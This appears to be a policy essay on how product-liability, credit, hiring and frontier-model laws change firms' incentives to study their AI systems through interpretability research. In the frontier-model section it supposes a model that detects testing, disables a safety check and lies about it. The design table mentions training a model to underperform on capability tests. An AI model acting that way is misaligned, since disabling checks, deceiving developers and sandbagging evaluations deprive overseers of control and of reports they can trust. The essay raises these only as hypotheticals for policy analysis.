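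A claimant who makes a plausible case can get a court order requiring the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The kidney memo would almost certainly qualify. According to the directive's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a defendant may also have to create new documents, but only by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, so the company would apparently not have to run a new study of its network. If a rival that had never studied its own model handed over its logs, weights and test results, the patient would learn much less from them than from the memo.

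The rival is worse off at the next stage. The patient normally has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her overdose. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain the AI system. If her experts think it 60% likely that the app was at fault, she might lose in a country that ordinarily demands a high degree of probability. With the presumption, she wins unless the company can rebut it, which will be hard for a company that does not know how its network chose the dose.

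A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts must judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the company itself knew. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the previous directive in 1997. Its adviser said that nobody could expect a European manufacturer to know of a discovery published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria. An interpretability method that one laboratory keeps secret is presumably not accessible to its competitors either. Once the laboratory publishes the method, every manufacturer that could have used it to find a defect has a weaker defence.

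| Rule | Maker that has studied its model | Maker of an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evidence | Worse off if a study revealed a fault | Better off, with less to hand over |
| Presumption of defect or cause | Better off if it can show what really happened | Worse off, since it has little to rebut the presumption with |
| State-of-the-art defence | Loses it if it found the fault by accessible methods | Loses it too if others could have found the fault |

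On balance, a company is better off understanding its network. If the app was at fault, the patient has a good chance against either company, using the memo against the one that understands its network and the presumption against the one that doesn't. If the app was not at fault, perhaps because a faulty glucose sensor sent it a wrong reading, the company that understands its network can show this, while the other may have to pay for harm it did not cause. Ignorance helps mainly when a fault is so subtle that victims never suspect the software, because they then have no claim plausible enough to obtain evidence.

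A company that repairs a fault also gets some protection, because releasing an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Leaving the fault alone is riskier, since a manufacturer that still controls its software can't escape liability by arguing that the product became unsafe only later because it wasn't updated.

None of this helps someone wrongly refused a loan by the bank's network, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims under national law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for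 new liability rules and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough.

Countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other states had drafts. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). In November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) still listed Austria and Bulgaria as working from drafts. Wolf Theiss expects court-ordered disclosure to be a significant change in countries where it has been rare. Businesses also want to know how courts will apply the presumptions, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that an industry group has asked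 the Commission for guidance.

### Negligence and warnings in the United States

American law gives more protection to makers who don't know of a risk. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts once applied strict liability to badly designed products, but an influential 1998 restatement of the law moved them towards weighing a design's risks against its benefits, which is closer to negligence. A court will ask whether the maker knew or should have known of a risk, which generally includes any risk that reasonable testing would have revealed.

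Few companies study their products' internal computations in depth, so a jury would have trouble finding that a reasonable insulin-app company must do so. A company that ran the usual tests and missed the kidney problem has a respectable defence, but it would have hardly any if it had also paid for an interpretability study and did not act on the result. The legal penalty therefore falls on companies that do this work early, and it should shrink as the work becomes routine and courts begin to expect it of everyone.

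A company can usually avoid the penalty by acting on what it finds. Makers have a duty to warn users of known dangers, and telling doctors not to use the app for patients with weak kidneys costs much less than retraining the network. The company would then have fewer overdoses to pay for and a better record to show a jury. The federal rules of evidence also bar victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, but that protection doesn't cover a study made before the accident.

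Vague findings expose a company to more legal risk than clear ones. Suppose an interpretability tool flags 500 groups of units as possibly unsafe, and only five of them are. The company can't investigate all 500, and users wouldn't read a warning about each. After an accident, the victim's lawyers need to find only the one entry that matches it, which will look like a clear warning in hindsight. Better tools would reduce this problem by raising fewer false alarms.

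A developer can also try to blame the user. Rane discusses a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla argued that the driver should have stepped in, but the jury was not persuaded. If courts expect less foresight from users, they will look harder at what the developer knew. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would extend this area of law by letting victims sue AI developers over defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary.

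### When a bank must say why it refused a loan

US credit law more directly penalises lenders for not understanding their models. A lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific main reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. This rule is in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it has no exception for models the lender can't explain. Amodei has described the inability to see inside models as a legal obstacle to using them for mortgages.

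The rule suits a traditional scorecard well. The official commentary lets a lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored just above the passing mark, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. If she got 20 points for payment history and they averaged 60, the lender can report payment history as a reason. A neural network does not award separate points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a tool such as SHAP, and the estimate may be wrong.

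Nita Farahany, a law professor, gives an example of how wrong a lender's explanation could be. The lender cites Sarah's late payments, but the model's decision was actually based on her shopping at the same stores, living in the same zip code and having similar browsing habits to people who defaulted. If the lender discovers this, it can't honestly keep citing late payments. The true reason is awkward to put in writing, and it could expose the lender to a lawsuit because neighbourhoods in American cities are often divided by race.

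A lender that does not investigate still violates the rule by sending inaccurate notices. The regulation forgives some mechanical and clerical errors, but only if the lender had procedures to prevent them and corrects them once it finds them. Relying on a misleading explanation tool probably would not qualify. In practice, though, Sarah cannot see inside the model, and an examiner may not look. The bank's safest course is to use a model whose reasons follow from its design, as Equifax does with its constrained network. This rewards interpretability, though more for building simpler models than for explaining complicated ones.

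### The risk of finding a fairer model

The problem has been more acute for lenders looking for fairer models. Suppose the bank's network refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. Its engineers then train a second network that predicts defaults just as well but refuses only 25% of Black applicants and the same 20% of white ones. Lawyers call the second network a less discriminatory alternative. Engineers usually find one by training many versions and comparing them, but interpretability work can help them find the factor that causes the gap.

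Under the theory of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The lender can defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but loses if an alternative would meet that need as well with less unequal effects. A bank that finds the second network but keeps the first has therefore done the hardest part of the plaintiffs' work, since they might never have found the second network without the bank's data and computers.

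Regulators used to counter this incentive. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that its examiners had told some lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives. An executive order that April told federal agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. A year later the bureau went further with a new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau now maintains, for the first time in nearly 50 years, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the rule as one of several steps the Trump administration has taken to curb fair-lending supervision. The National Consumer Law Center criticizes the rule in the title of its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit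 Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

The bank now faces less legal risk if it finds a fairer model, but it also has less reason to look for one. Some risk remains, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the act, so a memo from 2026 could still matter under another administration. Mortgage lenders are also covered by the separate Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, and some states allow such claims under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which the state had accused, among other things, of failing to test its AI model for unequal effects.

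Basing liability on intentions instead of effects could even make some knowledge legally riskier to have. Suppose the engineers find a group of units that computes an applicant's probable race from her address and shopping habits, and that switching it off barely affects accuracy. If the bank keeps using the network unchanged, a plaintiff can argue that it now discriminates deliberately. Knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it, as the bank would argue, but its case would be much easier to defend if nobody had examined the network.

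### Reporting duties for the largest models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their scope depends on computing power and revenue. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that explained every neuron in such a model would still have the same duties. The bank's loan network is far below the threshold.

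An internal finding can still require a covered developer to file a report. California requires it to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours. Most of the incidents on California's list involve actual harm, such as injuries after someone steals a model's weights. But the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

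Suppose researchers find units that become active when a model recognises that it is being tested. The discovery is worrying but probably not an incident, since the model has not yet used the ability against anyone. If the developer then monitors those units in everyday use and catches the model disabling a safety check and lying about it, the developer probably has to report this if the increase in risk is serious enough. A developer without the monitor might never notice and would have nothing to report. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests using interpretability tools to detect incidents that developers must report under the EU AI Act. The public would benefit, but the developer would be paying for a tool that adds to its own paperwork and bad publicity.

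Findings that fall short of an incident can also limit what a developer may publish. California's largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and no covered developer may make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer has found signs of hidden abilities, it can no longer use that excuse for a reassuring summary that omits them.

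The penalties are modest for companies of this size, at up to $1 million per violation in California. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the state penalises failures to report but creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. A developer therefore risks more by hiding an incident it has found than by failing to look for one.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

Companies may have to hand over internal findings even where no law requires them to report anything. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed issuing subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from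 Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC is using its general power against unfair or deceptive practices, so it will probably compare what companies told the public with what their staff knew. A developer with a large interpretability team has more documents showing what its staff knew. But a company that knows little is still at risk if it advertises confidently, because the FTC has long expected companies to have a reasonable basis for their factual claims. For example, a company that promises parents a safe chatbot needs evidence that the chatbot is safe. A company can also protect itself by making fewer claims, which is cheaper than studying its model further.

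### Strict liability, immunity and privilege

Strict liability removes most of the benefit of not knowing what a model does, because a developer that must pay for the harm either way has good reason to find the fault first. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute argues in its summary of the bill that this gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

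Two weaknesses remain. The first is that a victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm. An internal study could provide that proof, so a developer might prefer not to do one. *The Conscience Fallacy* proposes to address this by requiring developers that keep their methods closed to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that can explain its model would have a much better chance of proving this. The second weakness is bankruptcy. A developer with $2 billion in assets has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $5 billion or $50 billion, since it couldn't pay either amount.

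The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), a U.S. Senate bill, takes the opposite approach. It would give AI developers immunity from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products for clients. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's data, tests and limits, publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about known failure modes. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

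The bill rewards developers for publishing what they know, but does much less to make them study their models. A developer that discovers a new and serious failure mode must update its documents within 30 days or lose immunity for later harm that the delay causes, while one that never discovers the failure has nothing to update. The bill also requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which keeps a developer from falling far behind its competitors, but developers would all meet that test if none of them studied their models. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, filed in February 2026, would similarly shield frontier developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, so a developer could lose this protection because of its own research.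 *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against a cruder version, blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard.

A third option is to keep the findings out of court. Oregon did this for companies' environmental audits in 1993, and other states followed. Such a privilege usually protects the audit report and not the underlying facts, so a victim of pollution can still test the river. Someone harmed by a model may not be able to gather equivalent evidence, because only the company can run experiments inside its network. A privilege could therefore hide the only good evidence of a fault. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by protecting only firms that repair what they find.

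Regulation B already gives lenders a privilege to keep the results of a self-test confidential if they take appropriate corrective action when the test shows a likely violation. But the test must produce information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. Sending testers to pose as borrowers qualifies, while a statistical analysis of past loans does not. Running the network on thousands of invented applicants might qualify, since their scores appear in no file. Studying its internal units is harder to classify, because a court might treat the weights as a record the bank already had. The test must also be designed to check compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB now believes the act does not prohibit unintended disparities, so the privilege may no longer cover tests that look for them.

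## When does a carve-out make interpretability work pay?

Whether a study of the bank's loan network is worth the money depends on what an exemption would save, how likely the study is to win one, and how else the bank could get one. The simple calculation below uses invented figures to show how these factors combine.

### The bank's decision

If the study persuades the regulator to exempt the network, the bank saves C, the cost of complying with the rule. The chance of this is p. The engineers also learn things that help them improve the network, and this benefit, B, does not depend on the exemption. The work costs I. The bank also expects a legal cost, K, because a victim's lawyers may one day use what the engineers find. The study is worth paying for if

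pC + B > I + K.

Suppose, in millions of dollars, that C is 2, B is 0.4, I is 1 and K is 0.3. The condition becomes 2p + 0.4 > 1.3, so p must exceed 0.45. If the rule offered no exemption, the bank would lose $0.9 million on the study. An exemption that the bank can earn by understanding its system could therefore make worthwhile a study that it would otherwise refuse to do.

But the bank could also replace the network with a simple model that is certain to be exempt. If the simple model's worse predictions cost the bank 1.2, replacement leaves it 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 better off. Studying the network yields 2p − 0.9, which is more than 0.8 only if p, the chance of winning the exemption, exceeds 0.85.

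The table shows the bank's best choice as the chance of exemption and the performance loss vary.

| Chance that the study wins the exemption | Loss of 0.6 | Loss of 1.2 | Loss of 1.8 | Loss of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Simplify | Simplify | Simplify | Neither |
| 50% | Simplify | Simplify | Simplify | Study |
| 70% | Simplify | Simplify | Study | Study |
| 90% | Simplify | Study | Study | Study |

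If the performance loss is below 0.9, the bank simplifies even when a study is certain to win the exemption. If the loss is above 2, simplifying costs more than it saves, and the bank studies the network whenever p exceeds 0.45. The exemption therefore encourages interpretability work most where simple models perform badly. In credit scoring, where a simple model may do nearly as well, the exemption mostly encourages banks to simplify.

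An exemption can also stop interpretability work that a bank would otherwise have done. Suppose another bank expects an engineering benefit of 1.5 from studying its network. Without an exemption, the study has a net benefit of 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, so the bank goes ahead. If the regulator then exempts only simple models, replacing the network becomes worth 0.8, so the bank replaces it and drops the study. The EU AI Act comes close to creating this incentive, since a hand-written rule engine can fall outside the Act but a neural network almost certainly cannot, even if the bank can explain how it works.

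### What changes the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time and ignores the option of simplifying.

| Change | Chance of exemption needed for the study to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| The findings carry no legal cost | 30% |
| The legal cost rises to 1.0 | 80% |
| The exemption saves 1.0 instead of 2.0 | 90% |
| The bank retrains three times and spends 0.3 on updating the study each time | 90% |
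| Ten lenders with the same network share the cost of the work | Any chance at all |

In practice, an exemption often saves little. The US guidance on bank models is not binding, for example, so a bank gains little by escaping it. If the saving falls below 0.9, no chance of exemption is high enough to make interpretability work pay. Sharing the cost of the work helps most, which favours vendors that sell one model to many lenders.

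The calculation also assumes that the bank cares only about the average result. With a 50% chance of exemption, the study gains the bank 0.1 on average, but the bank ends up either 1.1 better off or 0.9 worse off, so a cautious manager might well decide against the study.

Cheap explanations are a more serious problem. Suppose the bank could instead give the regulator a post-hoc chart that costs 0.1, teaches the engineers nothing and creates no legal risk. If the regulator is 60% likely to accept whichever one the bank submits, the bank gains 1.1 from the chart and 0.3 from the full study. The study would be the better choice only if its chance of winning the exemption were more than 40 percentage points higher than the chart's. That is unlikely if the regulator cannot tell good explanations from bad ones. The US exemption for medical decision support already has this weakness.

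The bank might also study the network to write better rules to replace it. Replacing the network immediately loses 1.2 in performance, and the study costs 1.0. Even if replacement removed the legal risk, studying the network first would be better only if the improved rules recovered more than 1.0 of that loss. They could if the network's advantage came from one or two patterns that a person can write down, but probably not if it came from hundreds of small interactions.

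### Simple models or audited complex ones

A bank that simplifies its model saves money, but its lending may not improve by the regulator's standards. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two ways of regulating a lender whose aims differ from the regulator's. The regulator can require a simple model that it can read in full, or it can allow a complex model and audit a simple description of it, such as a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few chosen variables. Under the second approach, the regulator sets the values this regression must produce, and the lender can choose everything the regression does not capture.

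Which works better depends on why the two sides disagree. If they care about different groups of borrowers but agree on each borrower's true risk, a flexible model can serve both, because it can be accurate for everyone. A simple model has to compromise between the groups. If they want different scores for the same borrower, the audit is better when

smallest average of (f − r − s)² < smallest average of (r − s)².

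Here f is the lender's ideal score, r is the regulator's, and s is the best simple formula for each side's task. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model misses. If the audit misses 0.01 and the simple model misses 0.03, the regulator should allow the complex model. A simple model is better only when the disagreement is large or hard to describe, or when the simple model is nearly as accurate.

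The regulator also has to audit the right variables. In one of the paper's examples, borrowers with a home-equity credit line are safer than average in good times and riskier in a downturn. A lender averages the two effects, while a regulator worried about downturns wants the credit line to count against the borrower. An audit of how the model treats past defaults might describe most of its behaviour and still miss this disagreement.

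Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a large set of decision trees that used 518 variables to predict repayment over two years, and the simple model was a linear regression on five variables. The regulator wanted to narrow the gap in scores between minority applicants and others. It could audit the five variables that best predicted repayment (an "agnostic" audit) or the five that best predicted minority status (a "targeted" audit). The table shows the gap in approval rates when the lender accepts everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

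| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, agnostic audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit almost closed the gap and added slightly more than half as much error as the simple model. In this case the lender and the regulator would both prefer the audited model, so an exemption that drew lenders towards simple models would leave both worse off.

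A second test, about economic downturns, gave a less clear-cut result. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently been rejected would all default in a downturn and all repay otherwise. The regulator cared only about errors in the downturn, while the lender gave the downturn a weight of 20%. The downturn error was 0.196 for the simple model, 0.178 for the complex model without an audit, and 0.156 for the complex model with the targeted audit.

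Blattner and colleagues conclude that audited complex models are better for both sides in this test too. That is true if the regulator designs the simple model, but an exemption usually lets the lender design it. Weighted as the lender would weight them, the reported errors come to 0.131 for the complex model with a targeted audit, 0.142 for the regulator's simple model and 0.123 for the lender's own simple model. A lender offered an exemption would therefore choose its own simple model, which gave the regulator the worst result in a downturn.

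These results depend on the favourable assumptions that the regulator has the same data as the lender and knows how their aims differ, and that the audit is free and describes the model accurately. A lender that wanted to hide something could put it in the part of the model the audit does not cover. A regression on five variables is also a severe restriction, and a scorecard with twenty or thirty factors would probably lose less accuracy. The main findings still held when the researchers doubled the number of audited variables to ten.

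Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument supports auditing but gives little support to interpretability research. An auditor can run the regression on the model's inputs and outputs without knowing anything about its internal computations. The bank would need to pay for a mechanistic study only if the regulator were worried about something that a few variables cannot describe.

### When firms must explain themselves to customers

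The bank might also earn money from explanations if customers value them. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two firms that compete on price, quality and how fully they explain their AI's decisions. A lender that explains little might tell a rejected applicant how two of eight factors affected her score, while one that explains fully would cover all eight.

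Apart from a fixed amount, a customer's benefit from a firm is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d.

Here q is quality, θ is how much the customer values it, and p is now the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an explanation that does not suit her. It grows with t, which measures how much explanations matter, and with d, the distance between the explanation she wants and the one the firm offers. It shrinks as the level of explanation, ξ, rises from 0 to 1. If t is 10 and d is 0.3, a customer loses 3 with no explanation, 0.6 at a level of 0.8, and nothing with full explanation.

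Full explanations can leave customers worse off, even though the model assumes they cost firms nothing. If both firms explain everything, customers have less reason to prefer one over the other, so the firms have to compete on price. Where customers care a great deal about explanations, this competition can push profits below zero. The firms then leave the market, and customers get no product. A regulator can avoid this by requiring partial explanations.

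Mohammadi and colleagues also found that a mandatory standard generally did at least as well as an optional one. Making the standard mandatory made no difference when customers chose mainly on quality, because both firms were willing to explain themselves anyway. At most one firm followed the optional standard when customers chose mainly on explanations. With no regulation in such a market, two firms using different methods would each explain up to a level of 1 − 1/(36βt), where β measures how expensive quality is. That level is about 94% if βt is 0.5. The firms stop short of full explanation to stay different enough to avoid a price war.

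The assumption that explanations are free makes these results hard to apply to interpretability work. It is reasonable for charts from open-source tools such as SHAP but not for a study that costs a million dollars. The model also assumes that explanations are truthful, that explaining a system does not make it less accurate, and that competitors and applicants cannot exploit what they learn. If applicants could use a full explanation to manipulate their scores, a lender would have another reason not to give one. The model also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, so lower prices cannot bring in new borrowers. If they could, the results might be more favorable to full explanations.

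The result about price wars is therefore a weak argument against requiring explanations from lenders, whose applicants probably care more about the interest rate. But it suggests that customers will not pay for deep interpretability work, because they value an explanation that satisfies them and cannot check whether it matches the network's internal computations.

### Why AI companies study their models

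The companies that do the most advanced interpretability research are rarely seeking an exemption. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, most of them from Anthropic, second only to the 31 on making better use of human feedback. Only two papers were on building systems that are safe by design, a category that includes formal proofs of safety.

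Delaney, Guest and Williams also expected interpretability to do little for the companies' reputation with customers but to help them hire technical staff. It could also help engineers build better models, though nobody can predict which improvements it will lead to. In the bank's calculation, these gains all belong to B, the benefit that does not depend on an exemption.

Regulation could make companies more or less willing to do interpretability work. Several governments were considering rules that would require explainable decisions, and a company might fear that progress in interpretability would bring such rules sooner by showing that compliance was possible. If the rules were coming anyway, a company that already understood its models would have an advantage over its competitors. Delaney and colleagues raised a similar concern that deliberately creating misbehaving models to study might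 encourage new regulation or provide evidence of negligence.

The bank's calculation can also include the risk that its research encourages regulation. If a successful study creates a 20% chance of a new duty that would cost the bank 1.5, the expected cost is 0.3, and the study needs a 60% chance of exemption to pay, up from 45%. But a new duty would apply to every bank, including those that did no research, and one bank's study would rarely decide whether a regulator acts. The fear of encouraging regulation therefore makes more sense for a leading laboratory, whose results can change what regulators believe is possible, than for an ordinary user of AI.

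The researchers inferred these incentives without interviewing the companies. They deliberately left out the values of founders and staff, which may explain much of Anthropic's interest in interpretability. A count of papers also misses unpublished work. Companies that feared interpretability would bring regulation might be expected to publish little about it, yet it was one of their largest areas of published safety research. This is evidence that the fear was not very strong, at least until mid-2024.

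The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since turned towards more practical work, which fits an explanation based on usefulness. An exemption could hardly have been the motive, because the state laws on frontier models offer none for understanding a model. These companies funded the work even though C, in the bank's terms, was zero for them.

### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

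New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools, gives some evidence of how ordinary firms respond when they can judge for themselves whether a rule covers them. Since July 2023, employers that use a covered tool have had to have it independently audited for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, the ratio is about 0.85. The law sets no minimum ratio, but one below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination law.

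Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool is covered only if a computer at least partly chooses its inputs and how much weight each receives. A tool is apparently not covered if a recruiter decides to give 10 points for a degree and 5 for each year of experience, but it can be covered if a regression produces nearly the same weights.

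For the law to apply, the tool's output must also be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or override other conclusions. A score that counts for 40% of the decision is covered if an interview and a written test count for 30% each. If the employer reduces the score's weight to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, the same software is no longer covered, regardless of how well anyone understands it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can stay outside the law by ensuring that human managers play the predominant role.

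An earlier draft of the rule covered only tools whose developers had refined them through cross-validation or with training and testing data, according to Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*. These are standard ways to check that a model works on new cases, so a developer could have escaped the law by skipping them. The city dropped this condition from the final rule.

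For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked how employers had responded. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
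| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, may not have known about the law, or may have decided that it did not cover them. Others may have still been looking for an auditor or have chosen to withhold a finished audit. Some may have emailed notices or posted the documents where the students could not find them. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, which the researchers called "null compliance". The sample also came largely from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, and the law was only a few months old.

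The employers' replies are some evidence that many had put themselves outside the law's scope. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. But few employers replied, and those with nothing to hide may have been more willing to reply.

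Some evidence also suggests that employers withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed two ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

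Employers had a financial reason to behave this way. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be about $27,000 a year. Publishing an audit, by contrast, might help applicants bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. *Null Compliance* describes this as an incentive for deliberate ignorance. The law has no safe harbour for employers that publish bad results.

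Enforcement has not resolved the uncertainty. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a review published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, found the city's enforcement ineffective. The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to figures from the review on an anonymous website, AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

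New York's law requires audits of outcomes, so it is only indirect evidence about interpretability, but it suggests that the bank's calculation leaves out the cheapest option. If a firm can decide for itself that it is exempt and nobody checks, it does not need to study its model or replace it. It can change a weighting, rewrite its description of how managers use the score, or assume that the rule does not apply. Wright and colleagues recommended basing the law's scope on a system's purpose, so that it would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer described its use.

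### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how an exemption changes what firms spend on interpretability. Blattner and colleagues used real credit data, but the lender in their analysis never decides whether to pay for research. Mohammadi and colleagues assumed explanations were free, Delaney and colleagues reasoned about motives, and Wright and colleagues counted published documents. The claim that exemptions for simple systems discourage interpretability work therefore rests on the rules and on a plausible account of how firms respond to costs.

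US regulators narrowed their guidance on bank models in April 2026, so researchers could test whether an exemption changes how much banks spend on explaining their models. They could survey large banks about this spending before and after the change, and compare systems that left the guidance with similar ones that stayed in. The comparison would be imperfect because regulators also relaxed the guidance for the models that stayed in, and banks were adopting language models at the same time. Researchers would also have to distinguish spending on charts for examiners from spending on finding out how a model works, and banks may not record the two separately.

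## Which rules would reward real understanding?

A legislature that wanted banks to understand their models could design an exemption in several ways. The table shows how five of these designs would apply to the loan network, assuming the bank wants the lightest duties for the least money.

| Design | What the bank would probably do | Who checks | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by technique | Replace the network with hand-written rules | Usually the bank itself | Present rules that a network learned as the work of credit officers |
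| Exclusion by a demonstrated property | Prove the property, or retrain the network until a proof succeeds | A regulator, before use | Choose a property that is easy to prove and matters little |
| Graded credit for evidence | Produce the evidence that saves the most testing per dollar | A regulator or recognised auditor | Split one finding into several |
| Safe harbour | Meet the cheapest condition and keep the paperwork | Usually a court, after someone is hurt | Help write a weak industry standard, then follow it |
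| Capability threshold | Nothing, because the network is far below any likely threshold | A regulator with its own tests | Train a model to do badly on those tests |

Exempting systems by technique gives the bank no reason to study a network it plans to keep, as the EU AI Act shows. The other designs can reward knowledge, but how much depends on details that vary widely among real proposals.

### Systems whose limits someone can justify

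*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the staff of the campaign group ControlAI, would let developers run an advanced AI system only if they first justify why it will stay within stated limits, such as being unable to break into other computers. According to *A Narrow Path*, nobody can currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before building it, so the rule would block many such systems for now.

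A ban can still encourage a lot of research if the regulator will make an exception for a system that its developers can justify. If permission to run a system were worth $10 billion, and $500 million of research had a 10% chance of producing an acceptable justification, the research would have an expected value of $1 billion, twice its cost. The incentive disappears if developers think no justification will ever satisfy the regulator. They would then do better to lobby against the rule or move abroad.

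The essay *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes AI that works within a set domain, where people can reliably reason about its possible effects. The hope is that firms would choose such systems without a ban. The essay argues that if developers could build them without giving up much short-term profit, they might replace general AI as the industry's main goal.

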